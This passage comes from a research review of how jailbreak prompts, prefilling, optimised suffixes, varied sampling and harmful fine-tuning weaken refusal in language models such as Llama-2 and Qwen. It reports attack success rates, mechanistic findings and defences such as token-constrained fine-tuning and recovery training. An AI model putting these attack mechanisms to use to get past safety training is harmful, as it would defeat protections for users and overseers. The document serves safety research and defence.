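Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, changed the attention heads. They studied one type of prompt, similar to prefilling, in which a phrase that invites continuation comes just after the user's message instead of inside it. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mostly refused when the phrase was inside the message, but complied much more often when it came after.

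To find the heads responsible, the researchers copied one head's activation at a time between a run in which the model refused and one in which it complied, and measured how the next-token probabilities changed. As printed, their formula gives the highest score to heads that have no effect, which is probably an error in the write-up, but the later tests do not depend on it. In Llama only a few heads mattered much, mostly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. The researchers then set the output of each important head to zero. They called the head a *safety head* if this made the attack succeed more often, and a *continuation head* if it made the attack succeed less often.

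Multiplying the outputs of three heads of either kind by five had the expected effects on the attack success rate in Llama:

| Heads multiplied by five | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Three safety heads | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Three continuation heads | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |

The columns are standard collections of harmful requests. With the prompt fixed, strengthening the safety heads makes refusal more likely, and strengthening the continuation heads makes compliance more likely. The competition that *JailbreakLens* inferred from attributions therefore has a causal basis, at least for this prompt class. Deng and colleagues also built a steering method that strengthens the safety heads and counteracts the continuation heads. It reduced the jailbreak success rate in Llama from 26% to 11% on JailbreakBench and from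 58% to 10% on MaliciousInstruct. Steering randomly chosen heads reduced it only to 24% and 53%, so the effect depends on which heads are steered.

The experiments stopped each answer after 32 tokens, which is enough to see whether the model starts to comply but not whether it gives a usable answer. Deng and colleagues leave open whether the same competition decides the outcome for suffixes, role-play or longer conversations. The safety heads also seem to support harm recognition in Llama but refusal itself in Qwen.

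### Evidence against a single mechanism

If all jailbreak prompts worked the same way, a classifier that learned to predict success from some attacks should also predict it for others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using 10,800 jailbreak attempts built from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They ran the attempts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that used the model's activations at the prompt's last token to predict whether the attack would work. One probe was linear, so it could only measure the activation along a single direction. The other two, a small MLP and a small transformer, could detect more complicated patterns.

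On attack methods that appeared in the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Kirch and colleagues then left the most successful methods out of the training data, one at a time, and tested the probes on the omitted method. Average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79% depending on the model and probe, and was often no better than guessing. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

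The low accuracy may have other causes. Most of the attacks rarely worked, so there were few successes to train the probes on. The median success rate of a method was between 2% and 26% depending on the model, and even the best method reached only 14% on Llama-3.2-3B. Transfer was best on Ministral-8B, where attacks succeeded most often, but Kirch and colleagues point to a different feature of that model, its lack of explicit safety training. A probe might also find the right feature but use the wrong cut-off for a new attack, and accuracy alone wouldn't show whether the cut-off or the feature was wrong.

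They then used the probes to steer the models on 100 plain harmful requests. For the linear probe, they added its direction to the activations or subtracted it. For the other two, they used gradient descent to adjust the activations until the probe predicted success or failure. Averaged over the five models, compliance changed as follows:

| Probe that guided the change | Pushed towards compliance | Pushed towards refusal |
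|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Linear | 27.8% | 15.2% |
| Transformer | 24.4% | 12.8% |
| MLP | 41.0% | 4.8% |

Kirch and colleagues take the MLP's advantage as evidence that models represent the relevant features non-linearly. Intervening with the MLP probe does show that it found something that affects behaviour. But the transformer probe is also non-linear, and it did about as well as the linear probe. Some of the MLP's advantage may instead come from the method of intervention, since the linear probe applies one fixed vector everywhere while gradient descent can compute a different change for every token. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there might be universal features their probes could not detect.

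Their result conflicts less with the transfer of jailbreak vectors than it seems to, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ball and colleagues compared requests with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreak attempts with failed ones. Effective prompts could all shift the activations in a common direction and still differ in what makes a particular attempt succeed. This would also help explain why the size of the shift predicts the success rate so poorly.

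### Safety features that other features hold down

A single direction may be too coarse to show how a prompt weakens refusal. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) uses *transcoders*, auxiliary networks that express an MLP's computation as a sum of many separate features. Each feature f reads the residual stream h along one vector, e, and writes to it along another, d. Its activation is zero unless e · h is large enough, and on any given prompt about 99% of the features are inactive.

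A feature can be inactive because nothing in the prompt activates it, or because other features cancel the input that would have activated it. An earlier feature g with activation a changes the input to a later feature f by a × (d of g · e of f). If that product is negative, g suppresses f. The total suppression of f is the absolute value of the sum of these negative contributions. Tools that examine only active features can't distinguish a suppressed safety feature from an unused one.

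The researchers first checked that refusal depends on the features they had selected. In each model, they set each of 50 candidate features to zero on harmful requests that the model had refused. Across five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, this turned at least one refusal into compliance for 78% to 100% of the candidates. Zeroing the most influential feature, in Gemma-3-4B, produced compliance in 82.5% of trials.

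The researchers then had another model rewrite refused requests until the rewritten version succeeded, and compared ten features in each of three models before and after the rewriting. In Qwen3-1.7B, one feature's activation fell by 80% while the suppression acting on it quadrupled. Of the 30 features, 20 became less active under the attack and 10 became more active. The feature behind the 82.5% figure became 16% more active, so an attack can evidently succeed without weakening a feature that refusal often depends on.

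Suppression rose for nearly all the features whose activation fell, and Swain and Dutta interpret this as the attack suppressing those features rather than failing to activate them. This doesn't quite follow, because the suppression figure counts only negative inputs, and the positive inputs may have fallen too. The comparison also pairs refused requests with successful rewrites. Rewording a request might lower these features whether or not the attack succeeds, so failed rewrites would be a useful control, as random suffixes were for Arditi and colleagues.

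They provide more direct evidence by leaving the prompt unchanged and increasing the activation of the suppressing features:

| Intervention | Change in the safety feature | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressors × 2 | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressors × 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors × 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random active features × 8 | −6% | 5% |

Suppression can therefore probably cause compliance on its own. But the suppressors also affect other parts of the model, so the 29% might not come entirely from the safety feature. In the reverse experiment, the researchers weakened the suppressors on a successful jailbreak prompt, or restored the safety feature to its earlier activation, but the model rarely went back to refusing. They conclude that refusal is spread over several features, and that restoring one is not enough.

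In Qwen3-8B, the features that scored highest on a measure combining input, suppression and importance for refusal tended to produce outputs pointing away from the refusal direction, yet removing them made the model comply. These features are therefore not simply pieces of that direction, and a study that measures only the projection onto it could miss part of what the attack does.

### How far the claim holds

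Many prompts that place a request inside fiction or another task seem to suppress the refusal direction, although the effect varies between models. Suppression also explains how optimised suffixes work in Qwen 1.8B, but in Llama-2-7B a stronger push towards compliance explains the measurements better. Results for role-play and automatic rewriting are mixed. For prompts that resemble prefilling, the evidence is about competing attention heads, and there is little on the refusal direction itself.

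Most of the evidence that jailbreak prompts lower the refusal signal is correlational. Interventions have shown that lowering the signal is enough to make a model comply and that strengthening it can block some attacks, but blocking an attack does not reveal how it worked. A closer test would restore all the affected refusal signals to their values for the plain request, leave everything else about the jailbreak in place, and measure how often refusal returns. Swain and Dutta restored one feature at a time, and refusal rarely returned.

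## Why do the first output tokens matter to both attacks?

A jailbreak prompt that weakens refusal usually changes the opening of the answer first, and the opening influences everything after it. In 2024 Qi and colleagues defined safety alignment as *shallow* if training has changed the base model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to produce a basic refusal. On this account, a jailbreak prompt or a short fine-tuning run only has to change those few tokens, because the model will continue the answer they begin.

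### What a refusal opening does

On the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened 96.7% with "I am unable". To see how much these phrases matter, the researchers went back to the base models and supplied the start of the answer themselves. This is prefilling, used here to produce a refusal instead of preventing one. The table gives the share of harmful answers:

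| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When its answer begins with a five-word apology and refusal, the base Llama model is almost as safe by this measure as the safety-trained one. This makes sense because in ordinary text, someone who opens this way seldom goes on to give the instructions, and the base model learned that pattern in pretraining. Safety training could therefore get most of its measured effect by teaching the model to begin with a refusal.

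This shows that a shortcut exists, but not that safety training takes it. To find out, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and base models at each token of the same harmful answer, using the KL divergence:

Dₖ = Σᵥ p_safe(v | x, y₍<ₖ₎) · log [ p_safe(v | x, y₍<ₖ₎) / p_base(v | x, y₍<ₖ₎) ]

Here x is the request, y₍<ₖ₎ is the part of the answer before position k, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Dₖ is zero if the two models give identical probabilities for the next token. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a harmful answer. If the safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the base model gives 0.10 and 0.90, the divergence is 2.22 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If, at a later position, the safety-trained model gives 0.70 and 0.30 and the base model gives 0.60 and 0.40, the divergence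 is only 0.02 nats.

The safety-trained models would not write the harmful answers needed for this comparison, so the researchers generated them with a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

They attribute the peak to gaps in the training data. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning do not naturally write ones that start explaining a crime and then switch to a refusal. In preference training, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely generates a harmful opening, so it gets almost no feedback on how to continue from one.

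The probability of a harmful answer h makes the problem clearer. If h₁ is its first token,

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can make this product zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second stays at 1. The model would then never start the harmful answer on its own, but would always finish it if someone supplied the first token.

A falling KL curve is not enough to show that a model is like this. Qi and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues (2024), who found that base and aligned models also differ less as an answer goes on when the topic is unrelated to safety. Later tokens are often easier to predict from the text before them, so two competent models tend to agree on them anyway. Better evidence is how a safety-trained model continues after a harmful opening.

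### Prompts that change the opening

Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the first tokens of harmful answers. Five tokens raised the attack success rate from near zero to 42.1%, ten to 51.5%, and forty to 57.0%, so most of the effect comes from the first few tokens. But the base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests without prefilling, so safety training probably has some effect even forty tokens into the answer.

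Optimised suffixes exploit the same weakness through the user's prompt. The optimiser usually maximises the probability of a short affirmative opening, which is an easier target than a complete harmful answer, and the attack relies on the model to continue from there. A suffix could make such an opening more likely by suppressing the refusal direction, as in Qwen 1.8B, or by pushing the model more strongly towards compliance, as in Llama-2-7B.

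Sometimes the opening changes by chance, because software normally draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Its settings determine how often it picks an unlikely token. When the researchers sampled answers under many settings and kept the most harmful one for each request, the ASR for Llama-2-7B-Chat was 54.9% on the 330 instructions and 84.3% on the MaliciousInstruct collection. One unlikely token at the start can be enough to avoid the refusal, and over many attempts the model is quite likely to produce one.

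This account explains less about prompts that place a request inside fiction or another task. These prompts also change how the answer opens, but often because the refusal signal was already weak when the model finished processing the prompt. The account also does not easily explain the answers He and colleagues describe, which begin with a refusal and then comply. If the opening alone determined whether the model refused, those answers should have stayed refusals.

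### What fine-tuning changes first

In harmful fine-tuning, the attacker trains the model on complete harmful answers, so the method doesn't specifically target the first tokens. Qi and colleagues looked for an effect on those tokens by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, in batches of 64. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% before training to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Six steps are fewer than four passes through the examples.

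The training loss, the length of its gradient, and the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models were all largest at the first few tokens. The KL measurement used the fine-tuned model's own answers to test requests, so the shift was not limited to the training examples.

The loss for one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token in the training example. If a harmful answer opens with a token that the safety-trained model gives a probability of 0.001, that token's loss is −log 0.001 = 6.9 nats. A later token with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats. The opening token contributes ten times as much to the loss because safety training made it improbable.

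However, the loss exaggerates how differently the two tokens affect the model. The model gives each possible token a score, called a *logit*, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of −log p with respect to the right token's logit is p − 1, which is −0.999 for the opening token and −0.5 for the later one. The opening token's derivative is therefore about twice as large, while its loss is about ten times as large. The effect on the weights also depends on the rest of the network, so the measured gradients, which were much larger at the start, are better evidence than this arithmetic.

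Large gradients at the first tokens may also explain why fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat assigns very high probability to a few friendly opening phrases when it answers harmless requests. Training examples for tasks such as summarising or writing database queries start directly with the answer, so they too produce large gradients at the first tokens. In fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the ASR reached 22.1% after 10 steps and only 25.5% after more than 600. For database queries, it was 13.6% after 10 steps and 14.9% at the end. Qi and colleagues hypothesise that the large early updates disrupt refusal openings as a side effect.

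Large gradients at individual opening tokens don't establish that the opening dominates the whole update, because a harmful answer can run to hundreds of tokens and training adds up the loss over all of them. With the invented probabilities above, the five opening tokens contribute 34.5 nats of loss and the 300 later ones contribute 208, about 86% of the total.

Gradients are vectors, so their directions matter too. If five opening gradients of length 10 all point the same way, their sum has length 50. The sum of 300 later gradients of length 1 has length 300 if they all point the same way, but only about 17 if their directions are unrelated. Real gradients will be somewhere in between, and a plot of average gradient length at each position doesn't show where. The same weights produce every token, so updates from later tokens might also change the opening. Restricting the change at the opening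 while letting the rest of the answer train almost normally is one way to separate these possibilities.

### Holding the first five tokens in place

Qi and colleagues ran this experiment as a test of a possible defence. Their training objective multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by a weight, which can be written as

wₜ = 2 / (1 + (pₜ / pₜ⁰)^βₜ)

where pₜ is the probability that the model now gives to the training token at position t and pₜ⁰ is the probability that the original model gave it. The constant βₜ sets the strength of the constraint. At the start the two probabilities are equal and every weight is 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01. With β = 0.1 its weight is still 0.89, so training continues almost as before. With β = 2 the weight has fallen to 0.02, and this example barely pushes the token's probability any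 higher.

The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for all the others. They also tried the same value at every position. The ASR figures below come from Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on the 100 harmful examples. The accuracy figures come from separate runs with the same constraints on grade-school mathematics, and measure how well the model could still learn a useful task:

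| Constraint during fine-tuning | ASR | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| β = 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| Strong on the first five tokens, β = 0.1 afterwards | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| β = 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| β = 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 2.1% |

With a weak constraint of β = 0.1 on every token, the ASR was 86.2%. Constraining the first five tokens more strongly, while leaving the rest at β = 0.1, lowered it to 4.6%. In Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the constraint on the opening lowered the ASR from 81.6% to 1.9%. So even if the later tokens account for most of the total update, changing them did not remove refusal in these models when fine-tuning could not change the opening much.

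That is strong evidence for the account, but the attack success rate (ASR) covers only plain requests, and the model presumably still opened most of its answers to those with a refusal. The constrained training might have made the model more willing to continue a harmful answer once someone supplied the opening.

The constraint also depended on increasing the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this gradual increase, the ASR after harmful fine-tuning was 29.1% instead of 4.6%. For another attack, in which the examples taught the model to describe itself as completely obedient, the ASR was 69.6% instead of 8.1%. The gradual increase matters because every weight in the formula begins at 1, so a few large steps at the beginning can change the first output tokens before the constraint takes effect.

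For some harmless data, nearly all the protection came from the gradual start and little came from the constraint. Ordinary fine-tuning on the dialogue summaries led to an ASR of 23.4%. Adding only the constraint left it at 23.1%, adding only the gradual start reduced it to 3.8%, and using both reduced it to 3.2%. These results fit the idea that large early steps cause the damage.

### Training a model to recover

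For the other remedy, Qi and colleagues tried to make the model refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer, rather than protecting the opening tokens. They wrote 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse from the start. In the other half, it saw between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to continue with the refusal. Text that switches from a harmful answer to a refusal is incoherent, so it hardly ever occurs in normal training data. They also mixed in harmless instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers to keep its other behaviour stable.

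After this training, the KL divergence from the base model was much higher at later tokens of harmful answers, so safety training now reached further into the answer. The model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its resistance to attacks changed much more:

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
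| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

The improvement against prefilling is unsurprising because the training examples have almost the same form as the attack. The results for suffixes and sampling are more interesting because no training example contained either attack. They support the claim that these attacks succeed partly because the model cannot recover from a bad opening. Suffixes still worked fairly often, perhaps because a suffix can keep influencing the model after the first few tokens.

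This experiment isolates the cause less well than the constraint on the first five tokens does, because the model received extra safety training as well as deeper safety training, and the table compares it with a model that received neither. A better control would be a model trained on the same 256 requests and refusals without any harmful openings. Qi and colleagues also had to retrain a finished chat model because they had no access to Meta's original safety training.

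Harmful fine-tuning still succeeded more than half the time. This is a limit on the shallow-alignment account, because extending safety training past the opening made the model harder to attack through prompts but left its weights easy to change. An attacker who trains on complete harmful answers can undo the model's tendency to recover along with its tendency to refuse. After fine-tuning on the harmless dialogue summaries, however, the retrained model's ASR was only 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original.

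### Where prefilling breaks refusal

Qi and colleagues worked mainly with output probabilities. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines activations during prefilling. Most of its experiments use Qwen2.5-1.5B, with some repeated on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini. A short affirmative prefill reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 100% to 15% in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium.

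Kwon trained a linear probe to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the activation at the last token of the prompt. The probe's direction then served as a harm signal that Kwon could add back during the attack. The question was where in the answer it had to be added to bring back refusal. The table covers a window made up of the prefilled tokens and the next 18 generated ones:

| Where Kwon added the harm signal | Harmful requests refused |
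|---|---|
| First position only | 9% |
| First half of the window | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole window | 41% |

Adding the signal to the first half of the window restored as many refusals as adding it to the whole window, and adding it to the second half restored very few. The first half ends after about seven generated tokens, so the result agrees with Qi and colleagues that the outcome depends on a few early tokens, but it suggests that the first token alone is not enough. Most of the effect depended on the prefilled tokens, since adding the signal only to tokens the model generated restored at most 3% of refusals.

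The meaning of the signal does not explain all of these restored refusals. In a closely related test at the same layer and strength, the harm signal restored refusal for 48% of requests, while random vectors of the same length restored it for 14% on average. In another of Kwon's controls, replacing the whole activation at the start of the answer with an average one from harmful requests restored refusal every time, but so did an average activation from harmless requests. Kwon therefore treats that result as disruption of the prefilled answer and not as evidence about harm.

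#### Why steering is a poor remedy

Adding the harm signal to every request can restore refusal, but it also makes the model refuse harmless requests. When Kwon added the signal only at answer positions, the model refused 48% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones. Adding it at every position, including the prompt, raised those figures to 58% and 40%. Changing the activations for the prompt makes the rest of the network process a harmless request as if it were harmful. With a stronger signal at answer positions alone, the model refused 74% of harmful requests and 28% of harmless ones, but doubling the original strength made the text break down.

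Kwon got better results with a different vector, the average activation early in the model's ordinary refusals minus the average early in prefilled answers. Adding this vector over the first half of the answer restored refusal for 74% of 100 new harmful requests, compared with 0% for a random vector of the same length. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. The same method restored refusal for 69% of harmful requests in Phi-3-mini.

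The experiment is evidence that the harm signal was the wrong vector to add. A representation of harm can help cause refusal without being the same as the state of a model that is already refusing. Kwon takes the result as evidence that refusal depends on a complex state and not on any single direction. The experiment supports this less well, because the difference between two averages is itself one vector, added in the same way as the others.

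#### What keeps the answer going

In the next experiment, Kwon stopped Qwen2.5-1.5B from attending to the prefilled text while it generated its first few tokens. The refusal rate rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. Kwon saw almost no effect from blocking an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, or from blocking attention to the prefilled text later in the answer.

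Most of this effect seems to come from the general tendency of language models to continue the text they are given, rather than from the prefilled text suppressing a safety mechanism. When Kwon repeated the experiment on the base version of the model, blocking early attention to the prefilled text still reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, harmful content fell from 68% to 30%. Safety training mainly affects what the model does when the prefilled text has less influence. The chat model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal tokens as the base model did.

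This fits the competition between continuation and refusal that Deng and colleagues found in particular attention heads, although Kwon's base-model control suggests that continuation needs no special safety-related mechanism to prevail. The evidence is weaker for larger chat models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, blocking attention still reduced harmful content, but Kwon reports that the return of refusals did not replicate cleanly.

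#### Why a monitor still reads the harm signal

During a prefilling attack, harmful requests that the model went on to answer had an average harm score between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the model, from the probe at the last prompt token. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average was 0.975 for those requests and 0.055 for harmless ones. The attack could not have lowered the score, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so text in the answer cannot change an activation in the prompt. Kwon acknowledges that the signal's survival follows from the architecture and is not an experimental finding.

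The experiment does show that the harm signal was strong to begin with but not enough to prevent compliance. The signal still had some influence. With a weaker prefill, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests, and the harm score predicted which ones somewhat better than chance, ranking a refused request above an answered one 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. Kwon concludes that the full-strength prefill overpowers the harm signal, which would otherwise make refusal more likely.

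A monitor can therefore read the prompt's activations and block a request regardless of how the model has begun its answer. Kwon's probe flagged all the harmful test requests and none of the ordinary harmless ones. But its average score was only 0.49 for harmful requests from a collection with different wording, and it flagged 12% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. An attack confined to the answer doesn't affect the probe's score, but a jailbreak prompt can, because it changes the text that the probe reads.

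### When the model reasons before it answers

The 2024 experiments used chat models that answer without reasoning first. In reasoning models, the first tokens may contain no decision about whether to comply, so safety training might have its main effect elsewhere.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to assess whether a request was malicious before answering it. They measured the KL divergence between each model before and after this training. The divergence stayed high along the response on safety data, instead of falling after the opening, and stayed low on general data. They interpret this pattern as deep safety alignment.

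The measurement is not quite comparable with the earlier one because Qi and colleagues used a base model that had only been pretrained, whereas Sun and colleagues started from a model that could already reason and answer questions. KL divergence also measures any change in the text, including a new style of reasoning. A model could write at length about safety, and differ from its earlier version at every token, without being able to recover from a harmful opening. The curve shows that training affected the whole response, but not how much protection each part provides.

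Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, deliberately kept the safety decision in one place. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a label such as "comply" or "refuse", and then the reply. To isolate the effect of training, they compared each trained model with one that had the same instructions but not this training. The KL divergence between the two was spread over the assessment, peaked near the label, and then gradually disappeared.

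The position of this peak is hard to interpret, so it isn't clear evidence that the old peak moved. All the models assigned probabilities to the same text, an ordinary reply from the original model without the special instructions. That reply would normally contain no label. The "position of the label" comes from the trained model's own answers, so the peak is about as far from the start as the label is in those answers, and not at an actual decision in the scored text.

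Ma and colleagues learned more by forcing the label. When they forced it to be "refuse", even the untrained models gave safe replies every time, much as a refusal opening had worked on the base models in 2024. Forcing "comply" made the untrained models much less safe, while the trained models remained much safer than the untrained ones. Training had therefore changed how the models replied as well as which label they chose.

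The researchers then forced a "refuse" label and prefilled the start of a harmful reply after it. A few prefilled tokens removed most of the untrained models' protection. The trained Llama model resisted short prefills well and lost its protection gradually as they grew longer. The trained Qwen3 model did only slightly better than its untrained version, and the difference disappeared with longer prefills.

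## What does harmful fine-tuning change inside the model?

Fine-tuning could make a model comply with harmful requests in two ways. It may change only the step that turns a harmful request into a refusal, leaving most of the network's processing as it was. Or it may alter the internal representations so widely that the old refusal mechanism no longer exists in a form anyone could switch back on. A jailbreak prompt leaves that mechanism intact, so how closely the two attacks resemble each other depends partly on how much of the mechanism survives fine-tuning.

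### Which stage of refusal fails?

In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) divided refusal into three stages: recognising that an instruction is harmful, opening the answer with a refusal, and completing the refusal without adding unsafe content. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in two ways, using ten examples for each. The first set paired harmful requests with answers that fulfil them. The second, which Qi and colleagues wrote in 2023, taught the model to adopt a new identity as an obedient assistant and introduce itself that way before answering.

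Both attacks raised the average harmfulness rating given by GPT-4 from nearly 1 to about 4.5 out of 5. The researchers compared the versions of the two models with the most similar ratings, so a difference in harmfulness is unlikely to explain any internal differences.

To trace how the original model recognized harmful instructions, they wrote 55 pairs of instructions that differed only in a few harmful words. They copied activations from the harmful version into a run on the harmless one and measured how much each copy raised the likelihood of "Sorry" over "Sure" as the first word of the reply. Information about the harmful words reached the template tokens after the instruction at about layer 10 and the last token of the prompt at about layer 14, and later layers turned it into a refusal.

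For each layer of the original model, Leong and colleagues then built a probe from the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions at the last prompt token. They applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned models. In the model with the obedient identity, the probes separated harmful from harmless instructions about as well as before. In the model trained on harmful examples, they still worked in the middle layers but did much worse after layer 19. The researchers conclude that training on explicitly harmful examples disrupts the harm signal in the upper layers, and that identity training does not.

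The upper layers may still hold the information despite the drop after layer 19, because each probe measures activations only along the original model's direction and would miss a signal that training had moved to another direction. The probes are also built the same way as the refusal direction, so they may partly measure an upcoming refusal. But they must also measure something else, because they still work on the identity-trained model, which complies just as readily.

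The second stage, the refusal opening, fails in both models. Leong and colleagues compared the logits of common first tokens before and after training:

| Change in the first token's logit | Harmful examples | Obedient identity |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | −14.9 | −6.6 |
| "Sorry" | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| Average of the suppressed tokens | −7.0 | −3.9 |
| Average of the boosted tokens | +4.1 | +3.9 |

If one token's logit rises by a and another's falls by b, the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's grows by a factor of e^(a+b). Based on the averages in the table, this ratio for a boosted opening and a suppressed one grows by a factor of about 66,000 after training on harmful examples and about 2,400 after identity training. Both attacks raise the logits of compliant openings by about the same amount, but training on harmful examples lowers the logits of refusals much more.

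The two attacks also differ in which components contribute to the change. In both models, the last layer's MLP contributed most, mainly by raising the logits of compliant openings, and attention in the layers after 23 also favoured compliance. Only training on harmful examples also made MLPs in roughly layers 18 to 23 work against refusal tokens, about where the probes began to fail. Identity training therefore seems to leave much of the refusal signal in place and outweigh it near the output, which resembles what He and colleagues measured for optimised suffixes in the same model. Both sets of measurements are only attributions.

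For the last stage, Leong and colleagues had the fine-tuned models continue openings of various lengths from the original model's refusals. Even 50 tokens of refusal cut unsafe answers by only about half compared with no opening. The identity-trained model generally did worse than the other, and Llama-2's default safety prompt helped only a little.

This result is surprisingly bad because, in the experiments by Qi and colleagues, a five-word refusal opening reduced the *base* Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers to 2.1%. The test requests and judges were different, but the gap is so large that fine-tuning has probably done more than return the model to its condition before safety training. Ten examples seem to have weakened even the base model's tendency to continue a refusal once it has begun.

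### Does the refusal direction move?

Training can also change the refusal direction itself. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked it during ordinary instruction tuning with no harmful examples. They trained the chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B for ten passes over 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 general instructions. At several points during training, they re-extracted the direction at every layer and computed its cosine similarity with the original.

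The direction drifted in all three models, and the biggest change came during the first pass. In the Llama models, the drift was larger in layers closer to the output. In Qwen2, it was largest in the middle layers but also considerable in the late layers.

Drift alone need not weaken refusal. If training turned the refusal direction and the later layers came to respond to the new direction in the same way, the model would refuse as before. To test whether drift does damage, Du and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

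total loss = ordinary loss + α × Σ |r̂ᵀh − r̂ᵀh₀|

Here h is an activation in the model under training, h₀ is the original model's activation at the same layer and token, and the sum runs over all layers and all tokens of the training answer. The penalty keeps each activation's projection onto the original refusal direction close to its starting value, while the rest of the activation can change freely. One version applied a mild penalty (α of 0.1 or 0.2) throughout training, and another applied a strong one (α of 1 or 2) only at the beginning, when the drift is fastest.

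| Average ASR | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Mild penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty at the start | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong start plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

The penalties reduced the drift and preserved much of the models' safety, with almost no loss on the reasoning task. The safety examples account for some of the improvement in the last row, since adding them without a penalty lowered Llama-2's ASR to 35.3%. The ASR is based on a search for refusal phrases, so it probably overstates how often the attacks succeeded.

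These averages cover two sets of plain requests and four kinds of jailbreak prompt, and fine-tuning mostly weakened the model's resistance to the jailbreak prompts. For Llama-2, ordinary fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score from 1.03 to 2.02 out of 5 on one set of plain requests, and from 1.01 to 4.29 on requests inside a fixed jailbreak template. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model comply with a jailbreak prompt that almost never worked before, even when its refusal of plain requests still partly works.

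Du and colleagues regard drift as a key cause of the safety loss. Their results are consistent with this, but the penalty also restricts training in general, especially in the version that starts with a strong penalty. Their main comparisons don't include a control that holds projections onto a random direction fixed, which would show how much of the protection depends on the refusal direction.

The method also worked less well when the training data included harmful examples. With 100 of them added to Llama-2's training set, the ASR was 67.1% without a penalty, 56.0% with the mild one and 39.8% with the strong start. On plain requests, the mild penalty did not help (the harmfulness score was 3.58 with it and 3.42 without it). Keeping the activations' projections near their old values is evidently not enough when the model is trained on answers that comply with harmful requests.

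*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar drift under purely harmful training. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on ten synthetic harmful examples steadily displaced its refusal cone, and the attack success rate rose along with the displacement. The paper presents this as evidence that the safety loss is a specific failure of the refusal geometry and not just general forgetting. But many quantities change steadily during training, so this correlation is weak evidence that the displacement causes the safety loss.

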